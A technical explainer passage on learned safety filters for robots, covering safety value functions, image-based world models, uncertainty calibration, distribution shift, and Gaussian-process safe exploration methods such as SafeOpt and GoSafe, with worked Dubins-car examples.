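# Epistemic uncertainty and conformal calibration in learned safety filters

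## What is a learned safety filter, and why must it know where its knowledge ends?

A safety filter sits between an autonomous machine's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes and allows, corrects or replaces it. Classical filters use equations of motion. A learned safety filter bases its predictions on recorded data instead, often camera images, so it can handle tasks for which nobody can write the equations, such as lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Its predictions are least reliable where data are sparse, and data on dangerous situations are usually sparse because people try not to damage robots while recording them. Designers therefore estimate how uncertain each prediction is and set the filter's thresholds from data, often by conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of scores on held-out cases. How much protection this provides depends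 on whether the uncertainty estimates stay accurate when the environment or the controller changes.

### The filter loop

The task policy is the controller that performs the machine's task. It may be a neural network, a hand-written program or a person with a joystick. At every control cycle, the task policy proposes an action and the filter predicts what would follow. If the prediction looks acceptable, the action goes to the motors. Otherwise, a backup policy designed only to keep the machine safe takes over. Some filters adjust the action instead of replacing it, but this section describes replacement because it is simpler. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, that this division is practical because developers can build the task policy without considering safety and the filter without considering the task.

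A good running example is the Dubins car, a small car that robotics researchers often use. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), the car drives at a fixed 1 metre per second and cannot brake. Every 0.05 seconds it can turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second, or go straight. A round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres stands in the middle of the floor. A state is the car's position and heading, and the failure set is the set of all states in which the car is inside that circle.

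The car has to act early to stay out of the failure set. At this speed its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it has to start turning about 1.02 metres from the centre. That is roughly 52 centimetres from the obstacle's edge, or half a second before impact. If the car goes any further without turning, a crash is unavoidable, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

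A hazard is a proposed action after which failure occurs or can no longer be avoided. For a car 1.05 metres from the centre, "straight on" is a hazard because one more step carries it past the last turning point, while "hard left" is still safe. A filter errs if it accepts a hazard, which is a miss, or refuses a safe action, which is a needless refusal. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy. A filter that refuses everything never misses, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return a robot that never moves.

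What counts as a hazard also depends on the backup policy. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) count an action as a hazard if the machine's actual backup, run for a fixed number of steps afterwards, hits the failure set or does not reach a region where it can stay safe. A backup that turned the car at half the rate would have to take over at 1.36 metres from the centre instead of 1.02, so any action that left the car between those distances would become a hazard.

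### The safety value function

To find the last point at which the car can still avoid the obstacle, engineers compute a safety value function. They start with a safety margin l, a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, l can be the distance to the obstacle's edge. The value V of a state is the smallest margin the car will have from then on if it steers as safely as it can, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. A car 1.5 metres from the obstacle's centre and heading straight at it has a margin of 1 metre, but even the hardest turn brings it to 40 centimetres from the edge, so V is 0.4. At 0.9 metres from the centre, the margin is still 0.4, but V is about −0.1 because even the best available turn takes the car about 10 centimetres inside the obstacle.

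The definition leads to a recursion. The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin later, whichever is smaller, and "later" assumes the best next action. In symbols, V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(next z)}, where a runs over the possible actions. For a system with few variables, a computer can solve this on a grid, though Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. Beyond that, researchers approximate V by reinforcement learning, that is, by improving an estimate over many trials, and for this they use a discounted version:

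V(z) = (1 − γ) · l(z) + γ · min{ l(z), max over a of V(next z) }

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size, so exactly one solution exists. Repeated updates may not converge to a single answer without discounting. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the discounted value converges to the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1.

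Discounting changes what the value means, a problem that *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises for some discounted formulations in general. Take a state with a margin of 0.4 whose best successor has a value of −0.1. The undiscounted recursion gives −0.1, which means a crash is certain. With γ = 0.9 the result is −0.05, still negative. With γ = 0.75 it is +0.025, so a state from which the car must crash is classified as safe. The error always raises the value, because the extra term mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the minimum it replaces.

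The filter turns V into a switching rule with a threshold δ. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above δ, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the backup policy applies the action that leads to the highest V. In theory δ should be 0, but designers set it higher in practice. Nakamura and colleagues, citing numerical errors and delays, used 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real robot arm. Raising δ lets fewer unsafe actions through but blocks more safe ones. Designers often choose δ by hand, and conformal prediction is one way to choose it from data.

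### Learning the filter from images

Nakamura and colleagues proposed latent safety filters for objects such as a bag of Skittles, whose equations of motion can't be written on one line as the car's can. Their design starts with a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of an action. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and its transition model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on images labeled "safe" or "failed" supplies the margin l. Reinforcement learning then runs the discounted recursion entirely on the world model's predictions, so training the filter doesn't require crashing the robot again.

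The design was tested on the car problem, which has an exact solution for comparison. The world model learned from 2,000 recorded drives with random steering, and its latent state had 544 dimensions, although the car's true state has three. The resulting filter misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter with access to the true state and dynamics misclassified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 difficult but survivable starts, the image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for the policy with access to the true state and dynamics. In the manipulation task, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%.

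Those are good numbers for a filter that works from pictures, but in the car test they depend on recordings that covered the floor thoroughly and included crashes. Even a perfect solution of the recursion would protect the robot only "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. The solution is also imperfect, and Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on neural-network value functions come with no guarantees.

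### Where the data run out

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives with no right turns, the filter labeled states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Such errors cause needless refusals, which are inconvenient but do no damage.

The opposite error, mistaking an unsafe action for a safe one, is worse. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the car must avoid a round region and a rectangular one. The world model is trained on data in which the car never enters the rectangle, and is then used to predict a drive straight into it. The predicted images look fine up to the boundary, but then the car vanishes from the rectangle and reappears in a safe spot elsewhere on the floor.

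Researchers call such plausible but false predictions hallucinations, and they also occur in larger models than the car's. For *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the model could reconstruct the walls of a different maze from its training data. In its predictions of Pong, the ball could teleport back into play after a point. The errors were concentrated in rarely visited states, and three warning signals computed from the model each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of its predictions. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly caused by poor data coverage, though they have not tested this on larger models or on real robots. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes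 a mechanism that would be consistent with the car's jump. In a widely used type of latent world model, predictions that start from unfamiliar states tend to drift back toward states that are well supported by the training data. The paper presents this as an observation from plots of the model's behaviour, not as a settled finding.

The recursion can spread the error from a single bad prediction to many states. Suppose a car is just outside the rectangle, too close to turn away. A correct model would give every action a negative value. The hallucinating model predicts that driving in leads to a safe spot, and because the recursion takes the maximum over actions, that one prediction makes the state look safe. The states leading up to it then inherit the high value. Worse, the backup policy picks the action with the highest V, so it may steer the car into the rectangle. *Towards Safe World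 Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the general pattern, in which optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adds that filters then intervene late when the machine most needs them.

Better training data would help, but no team can record every accident in advance. The alternative is to detect when a prediction goes beyond what the training data supports and trust it less. UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, counts sufficiently uncertain predictions as failures. To do this, it must quantify how much of its uncertainty is due to limited data.

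### Ignorance and noise

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the process itself and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. More data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty but could reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may answer fifty-fifty both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

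On loose gravel, the same steering command carries the car a few centimetres to one side or the other. More recordings measure this scatter more precisely but don't reduce it. In the rectangle, by contrast, the model lacks examples. Seo and colleagues isolate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which comes from this lack of examples, because a filter that doesn't separate the two may refuse safe actions because of ordinary noise, or fail to reject a prediction made outside the data.

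The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something new can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A tyre-grip sensor, for example, would make part of the gravel's scatter predictable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some ignorance remains after any amount of the usual data but disappears after one observation gathered differently. Similarly, ten thousand more laps by a cautious driver who avoids the rectangle would teach the model nothing about it, but one staged crash would teach it a lot. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction as overloaded, and warns that a standard estimate of the reducible part can be far off. The distinction is still useful for a safety filter, which should respond to noise by keeping a larger margin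 and to ignorance by staying away or collecting data.

### Right order, wrong size

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly but get their size wrong. Suppose the model predicts a typical error of 1 centimetre on open floor and 3 centimetres beside the rectangle, and the real errors are 10 and 30. The estimate is correctly higher beside the rectangle, but both values are ten times too small, so a filter that keeps a distance of twice the predicted error leaves 6 centimetres there when it needs 60. Multiplying every estimate by ten fixes this. If the model instead predicted its smallest errors beside the rectangle, where the real errors are largest, neither rescaling the estimates nor choosing a different threshold would help.

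Statisticians measure the ordering and the scale of uncertainty estimates separately. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a paper on simulated atoms, measures ordering by the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error. To measure scale, it sorts predictions into bins by predicted variance and compares each bin's average predicted variance with its average squared error.

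*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that a robot world model's uncertainty estimates tended to rise with its errors but were much too small. Errors were 2.1 times the estimated epistemic standard deviation one step ahead and 11 times 128 steps ahead. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval of one standard deviation on either side of the prediction should contain the true value about 68% of the time. It did so 36% of the time at one step and 8% at 128 steps. Epistemic estimates leave out noise by design, which may explain some of the shortfall. Estimated uncertainty and error rose together in 35 of the 45 predicted dimensions at one step and in 44 at 128 steps. Because the ratio of error to estimated uncertainty grows with the horizon, no single correction factor would fix the scale at every horizon.

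A model is calibrated when its stated frequencies match the actual ones, so that its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the predicted set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for almost every particular input. If the car spends 5% of its steps near the obstacle, and its intervals contain the truth 95% of the time elsewhere but never near the obstacle, marginal coverage is still about 90%, even though the intervals are worthless in the one place where the filter is needed.

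### Three ways for conditions to change

A filter's designers measure calibration on recorded data, but the car later drives somewhere else. Under covariate shift, different states and actions occur, but the outcome of each stays the same. If the car from the last paragraph moves to a cramped room where it spends half its steps near the obstacle, coverage drops from about 90% to under 48%, even though neither its physics nor the model has changed.

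Under dynamics shift, the same action in the same state has a different result. Cao and Bansal put a slippery zone on the floor that makes the car 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. If the steering rate stayed the same, this would widen the tightest turning radius of the 1-metre-per-second car in the running example to 1.2 metres. The last point where the car could turn to avoid the obstacle would move from 1.02 to 1.20 metres from the obstacle's centre. A filter that relied on the old dynamics would let the car drive up to 18 centimetres too far.

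Policy-induced shift is a change in the states and actions that the car meets because the policy or the filter itself has changed. Suppose engineers retrain the task policy for speed with the filter switched on. The new policy cuts every corner as close as the filter permits, so the car now spends its time in the narrow band of states around the threshold, which the old recordings barely cover. At any single moment this may look like covariate shift, but the filter's own behaviour causes it, so a new threshold can cause another shift. Switching the filter on causes a shift even without retraining, because it adds abrupt evasive turns that no earlier drive contained. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the assumption behind their statistical guarantee can fail for this reason when the calibration data include no recovery actions.

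## How do Gaussian processes keep exploration inside a region known to be safe?

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near measured points and grows with distance from them, so it can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. To explore cautiously, a machine starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if the predicted safety margin minus several standard deviations is above the threshold. Theorems guarantee that, with high probability, such a machine never tries anything unsafe if their assumptions hold. Engineers can rarely check those assumptions, and most implementations subtract fewer standard deviations than the theorems require.

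Suppose the engineers of the car from the previous section want the shortest way past the obstacle, and can choose how far from the obstacle's centre the car begins its hardest turn. They know that a turn begun at 1.5 metres clears the edge by 40 centimetres. They don't know that a turn begun much closer than 1.02 metres ends in a crash, and each attempt to find that limit is a real drive.

### The model and its error bars

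A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function tends to change. The correlation between two values is 0.61 when their inputs are one length scale apart and about 0.01 when they are three apart.

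Before any measurement, this model predicts 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose engineers then measure values y at some inputs, with noise of variance λ. The prediction μ and the variance σ² at any input x become

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(x) holds those between x and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the measurements.

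The measured values y don't appear in the second formula, so the variance depends on where the engineers measured but not on what they found. Even a run of surprising results doesn't widen the error bars unless someone changes the kernel or the noise level.

Suppose engineers take one noise-free measurement and find a safety margin of 1 at x = 0. Writing k for the kernel value between x and 0, the formulas reduce to μ = k and σ² = 1 − k². If the machine subtracts β = 2 standard deviations, it may try any x where the lower bound, k − 2√(1 − k²), is at least 0. That requires k to be at least 2/√5, or about 0.894, which holds up to 0.472 length scales on either side of the measurement. For other values of β the limit is √ln(1 + 1/β²) length scales, so β = 3 gives 0.325. Far from the measurement, the prediction returns to 0 and the lower bound approaches −β, so the machine may not try points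 there.

But the length scale is an assumption. If the engineers assume 20 centimetres and the true value is 10, the machine is allowed to move up to 9.4 centimetres from the measured point when it should stop at 4.7. At 9.4 centimetres, the correct kernel gives a prediction of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the lower bound is −0.90, not 0 as in the engineers' model.

### A bound for all points at once

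Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, which sounds safe enough for one point. An exploring machine, however, compares every candidate setting after every measurement, and a single setting with a wrong interval may be the one it picks. The theorems therefore use a stronger kind of bound:

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ

The true function f is fixed but unknown, t counts the measurements, and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. The randomness comes only from the measurement noise. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) contrast a guarantee for the whole operating time with the more common one for each time step. For example, a machine with an independent 1% chance of an accident at each step has a 63% chance of at least one accident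 in 100 steps. The stronger guarantee, for the whole operating time, also lets each measurement depend on all earlier ones, which ordinary conformal guarantees don't allow.

In exchange, f must not vary too wildly, as measured by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different points. If f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. Steep changes increase the norm most. A function that falls from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 1.5 if it does so over two length scales, and at least 4.1 if it does so over half a length scale.

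Given an upper limit B on the norm, a valid β follows from a formula that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, trace to a little-used earlier result. For noise variances λ up to 1 it is equivalent to

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R bounds the size of the noise, and the determinant grows as informative measurements accumulate. Without noise, the second term is zero and β equals B. So β = 2 in the one-measurement example was correct for every function with a norm of at most 2, but the theorem does not support it for functions with a larger norm.

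### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm built on this bound. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest value of f while trying only settings where f is at least a threshold h. Users supply a finite list of candidate settings, a safe seed (one or more settings known to be safe) and a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which f can change. Each round has five steps.

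1. SafeOpt computes the interval μ ± βσ for each setting and intersects it with all earlier intervals, so the lower and upper bounds can only tighten.
2. It extends the certified set. A new setting joins if some certified setting has a lower bound that stays above h even after f falls at rate L over the whole distance between the two.
3. It lists the expanders, the certified settings where a result as good as the upper bound would certify at least one new setting.
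4. It lists the maximisers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, and which could therefore still be the best.
5. It tries the setting with the widest interval among the expanders and maximisers.

The car example shows how the certified set grows. Delaying the turn by a centimetre shifts the whole curved path forward by a centimetre, so the clearance falls by at most a centimetre and L is 1. If measurements are exact, the known clearance of 40 centimetres at 1.5 metres certifies every turning point down to 1.1 metres. Turning at 1.1 metres clears the obstacle by 6 centimetres, which certifies turning points down to 1.04 metres. Turning at 1.04 metres clears it by 1.2 centimetres. Each step is smaller than the one before, and the car approaches the last safe turning point without passing it.

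Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually comes close to the best reachable one. It cannot reach a better region that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

The proof also assumes that f stays the same. A new task policy that prefers different settings doesn't affect the guarantee, because the bound covers all settings, but a change in the dynamics can make old certificates wrong. SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate, since its intervals only tighten. If the car moves to the slippery floor from the previous section, where it drives 1.5 times as fast, a turn at 1.04 metres ends 11 centimetres inside the obstacle, yet SafeOpt still certifies that turn as safe.

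In their first experiment, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm assumed. SafeOpt was very unlikely to sample below the safety threshold, whereas GP-UCB, a standard search algorithm without a safety rule, often did. The other two experiments used existing real-world data. One chose electrode settings from 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. The other recommended films and counted a film as safe if the user rated it average or better. Starting from a film that one user loved, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe, while GP-UCB's fourth was not. Nothing ensures that the algorithm's assumptions hold for the film data, but the paper describes unsafe choices by SafeOpt there as very rare, which is weaker than the first experiment suggests but still encouraging.

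The paper also mentions that the algorithm can skip the Lipschitz constant and certify any setting whose own lower bound is above h, as in the one-measurement example. Many robotics versions do this, so they depend entirely on β and the kernel.

### When the robot must also get back

Engineers can reset the car after each drive and try any certified setting next, but a robot in open terrain has to travel to each place it tests and may be unable to leave. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) adapted SafeOpt to the robot's situation. A Markov decision process consists of states and actions that lead from one state to another. In their version, the engineers know where each action leads, but not which states or actions are safe.

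The SafeMDP algorithm goes to a state only if the lower confidence bound certifies it as safe, the robot can reach it, and a path through certified states leads back. To find the states with a path back, SafeMDP starts from the known region and repeatedly adds certified states with an action that leads into it, until no more qualify. Like the safety value function, this test considers where a state can lead as well as whether the state itself is safe. SafeMDP then identifies expanders, which are states where a measurement could certify new states as safe, and takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain one to measure there.

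The test used a terrain model of Mars that covered 120 by 70 metres at one-metre resolution. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and Turchetta and colleagues set the safety limit at 25 degrees. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Over 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety test crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope, and random exploration also ended with an unsafe move. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

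The theorem doesn't cover this run, though. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, well below the theoretical value, to show that less caution can suffice. They also tuned the kernel, which had a length scale of 14.5 metres, and report that they had to do so to get both safety and useful exploration. A rover that lands somewhere new can't tune its kernel this way.

### Planning with a guaranteed return

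SafeMDP requires knowing where each action leads. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) starts with only a rough model of the motion and uses a Gaussian process to learn that model's error. The method is a form of model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

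Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. After one step, the confidence bound gives a small region that contains the true state with high probability. The region after two steps must cover every possible outcome from every state in the first region, with the model's uncertainty added again. Koller and colleagues enclose each region in an ellipsoid because ellipsoids are easy to stretch, shift and add. They enlarge each ellipsoid to cover the errors of their approximations, and use feedback corrections within the plan to keep the ellipsoids from growing too fast.

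A plan is acceptable only if every ellipsoid satisfies the safety constraints and the last one lies inside a region where a known backup policy can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At the next step the controller looks for a new plan. If it finds none, the machine follows the old plan back to the safe region, where the backup policy takes over. The machine therefore always has a return path that is safe according to the confidence bound. The method requires a known safe region and a matching backup policy, which Koller and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to find for general systems.

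The test system was a simulated pendulum, half a metre long, whose motor is too weak to lift it back up once it leans too far. The initial data were 25 measurements from the safe region. With one-step plans, exploration barely left that region. Four-step plans gathered the most information. Five-step plans gathered less because the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, so the pendulum stayed closer to that region. This experiment, too, used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value.

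### When β is a guess

Setting β to 2 was common practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list published implementations with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and know of none before theirs that used a value the theory supports. The reason is that the original formula makes β very large. SafeOpt's proof sets β² = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ), where γ measures how much t measurements could reveal about the function. Even with γ set to a modest 1, β is about 363 after 20 measurements with a δ of 1%, and a machine that subtracts 363 standard deviations will rarely leave its seed.

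Tighter bounds have since removed most of that slack. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) compute β from the measurements actually taken, whereas earlier formulas allowed for the most informative measurements possible. In their tests with 50 noisy measurements and a squared-exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 for a δ of 10% and 4.88 for a δ of 0.01%. The true function stayed inside the bounds in all 10,000 repetitions for each of the 50 functions. A δ of 10% allows many failures, so even this bound is looser than necessary on such functions. These values of β are still usable, though they are more than twice the popular guess.

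Fiedler and colleagues then measured the effect of this guess. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function, with 20 measurements per run. One version used β = 2. Others computed β from the modern formula with a norm limit that was too low, correct or too high. The last version, LoSBO, bases safety only on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Performance in the table is the final choice's margin above the threshold as a share of the true maximum's margin.

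| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed β, norm limit 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed β, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed β, norm limit 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

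This test puts β = 2 at a disadvantage, because a function with a norm of 10 requires a β of at least 10. It would do better on functions with smaller norms, but engineers don't know the norm of their function. Their risk also depends on the one function they face rather than the average over a hundred. On the worst function in this experiment, more than a quarter of runs included an unsafe trial.

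Computing β properly still requires guessing an upper limit on the norm. With a limit of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the algorithm still exceeded its 1% failure allowance by a wide margin on the worst function. Doubling the limit as a precaution kept every run safe but left two thirds of them stuck at the start. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that would let engineers derive an upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Estimates from data don't solve the problem, since they generally bound the norm from below. In their 2025 summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that as long as safety depends on this limit, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

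### When the length scale is wrong

The theorems also assume that the right kernel is chosen in advance. In practice, engineers usually fit its length scale to the data, and during safe exploration all the data come from the small region already certified as safe. If the function is smooth there, the fitted length scale may be long, and the machine will take longer steps just as it enters a region where the function varies faster.

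Fiedler and colleagues tested this in 2021 with functions whose true length scale was 0.2 and a model that assumed 0.5. For a δ of 10%, 2 of the 50 functions left the bounds more often than allowed. For a δ of 0.01%, 13 did. The wrong length scale slightly lowered the computed β, from 4.20 to 3.88 for a δ of 10%, because measurements are more redundant under a smoother kernel. The lower β made the bounds narrower when they should have been wider. The violations appeared with only one of the two methods used to generate the test functions. With the other, more common method, all functions stayed within the allowed rate, so an experiment using only that method would have suggested that the wrong length scale was harmless.

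The 2024 paper repeated the exercise with SafeOpt itself and a length scale four times too long. It reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate can't be below the average. Either one is far above the 1% allowance.

One remedy is to assume a short length scale. According to the 2021 paper, its bound then holds unchanged, but this is slightly too strong. The same function can have a larger norm under a kernel with a shorter length scale, by a factor of up to (true length scale / assumed length scale)^(d/2) in d dimensions. An engineer who assumes a length scale of 0.2 when the true one is 0.5 may need a norm limit 1.6 times as high in one dimension and 16 times as high in six. Assuming a shorter length scale also means that the machine takes shorter steps and needs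 more measurements.

Another remedy is Fiedler and colleagues' bound, which allows for a wrong kernel by widening the interval according to the largest difference between the true and assumed kernels. In the test with the wrong length scale, the interval contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. The functions in these tests seem to have had a norm of 2, which would keep their values between −2 and 2, so an interval that wide would not rule out any possible value.

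### Relying on slope alone

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, decides which settings are safe without using the Gaussian process. It certifies a new setting x′ if a measurement y at some tried setting x satisfies y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h, where E is the largest possible noise. The Gaussian process still suggests which certified setting to try next, so a wrong β or length scale can slow the search but can't cause an accident. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

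The advantage is that engineers can often reason about slopes. For the car, L = 1 followed from a simple argument about shifting the path, and no similar argument would have produced a norm. But the rule can certify unsafe actions if L is too small. Had the engineers assumed a slope of 0.8, the first measurement would have certified a turn at 1.0 metre, which puts the car 2 centimetres into the obstacle. Estimating L by experiment doesn't solve this, because the experiments would also have to be safe. In the comparison above, LoSBO received a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function plus 10%, so its lack of safety violations confirms the proof but doesn't show how well engineers would choose L. LoSBO also loses the exploration guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck on some functions, though they didn't encounter any.

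Another approach adjusts β while the machine runs, making the certified set more conservative when violations become too frequent. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) reports a test in which SafeOpt exceeded its violation target, while a conformal version met its own. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses the same mechanism. This approach controls the rate of violations, so it suits machines that can survive a few.

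### Crossing an unsafe gap on a real machine

SafeOpt picks a setting for each trial and waits for the result, but on a robot, a controller can watch the trial and interrupt it. GoSafe (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such interruptions to search beyond the first safe region. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt and next learns from which states a known safe policy can still recover. Then it tries policy settings from anywhere, including uncertified ones, and switches to a backup policy as soon as the robot nears the edge of those states.

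Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to balance upright. After 20 rounds of SafeOpt and 100 rounds of learning where recovery was possible, GoSafe searched globally. Most of the global trials ended early, and the backup policy kept the pole up. Eventually GoSafe found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than any in the first. They report that the pole never dropped in several complete runs. Another method, which only discourages unsafe trials, found a similar controller much faster, in 28 and 18 rounds, but failed 10 and 7 times. They had given that method a length scale ten times as long to speed up its search, so the failure counts aren't a fair comparison of the two safety rules.

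GoSafe's β was also a guess, fixed at 3. GoSafe's lack of safety violations is encouraging evidence for its backup policy, but a handful of runs is too few to show that 3 was a safe choice. If 4% of runs were unsafe, as with β = 2 in the simulations of Fiedler and colleagues, ten runs would still all be safe about two-thirds of the time.

### More dimensions

The examples so far have had few variables because SafeOpt has to check every setting on a list. With 50 values per variable, the list has 2,500 entries for two variables and more than 15 billion for six. Fiedler and colleagues call algorithms of this type impractical beyond about three dimensions. Their variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the list by using LoSBO's rule, under which each measurement certifies a ball around the tried setting as safe. It searches inside each ball with standard optimisation software, but gives up the expanders.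 Other researchers search along random lower-dimensional slices of the space, a method that has been used to tune a particle accelerator.

A better search doesn't enlarge the region that each measurement certifies, and that region covers a smaller share of the space as the number of dimensions grows. In the one-measurement example, the certified region reaches 0.472 length scales in every direction. In one dimension, that is 47% of the interval that extends one length scale each way. The certified disc fills 18% of the corresponding square in two dimensions, and the certified ball fills 0.09% of the corresponding cube in six. If a function depends on only a few of its variables, a kernel that reflects this can make the certified region much larger, but someone has to know which variables matter.

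The image-based filter of Nakamura and colleagues describes the car with 544 numbers. With a standard kernel over all of them, almost every new state would be far from the data, so a Gaussian process would certify almost none as safe. A longer length scale would let it certify more states, but the filter's safety would then depend on a length scale that nobody has measured.

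## How do ensembles and Bayesian models turn disagreement into caution?

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Their predictions usually agree in situations that are common in the training data and may differ in others, so engineers use the spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Unlike Gaussian processes, ensembles work well with camera images and large datasets. An algorithm can respond to disagreement by reducing the reward for uncertain actions, ending a simulation early, requiring every network to predict safety, or forbidding uncertain actions. The safety guarantees for ensembles depend on the networks being right when they agree. A Bayesian bound on harm requires only that the true theory be among those considered, but its one experiment used a problem small enough for a computer to check every theory.

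### Training an ensemble

Each member of the ensemble is a probabilistic network. Given a state and an action, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for what happens next. If the recorded outcome is y, the training loss for that example is, up to a constant,

ln σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

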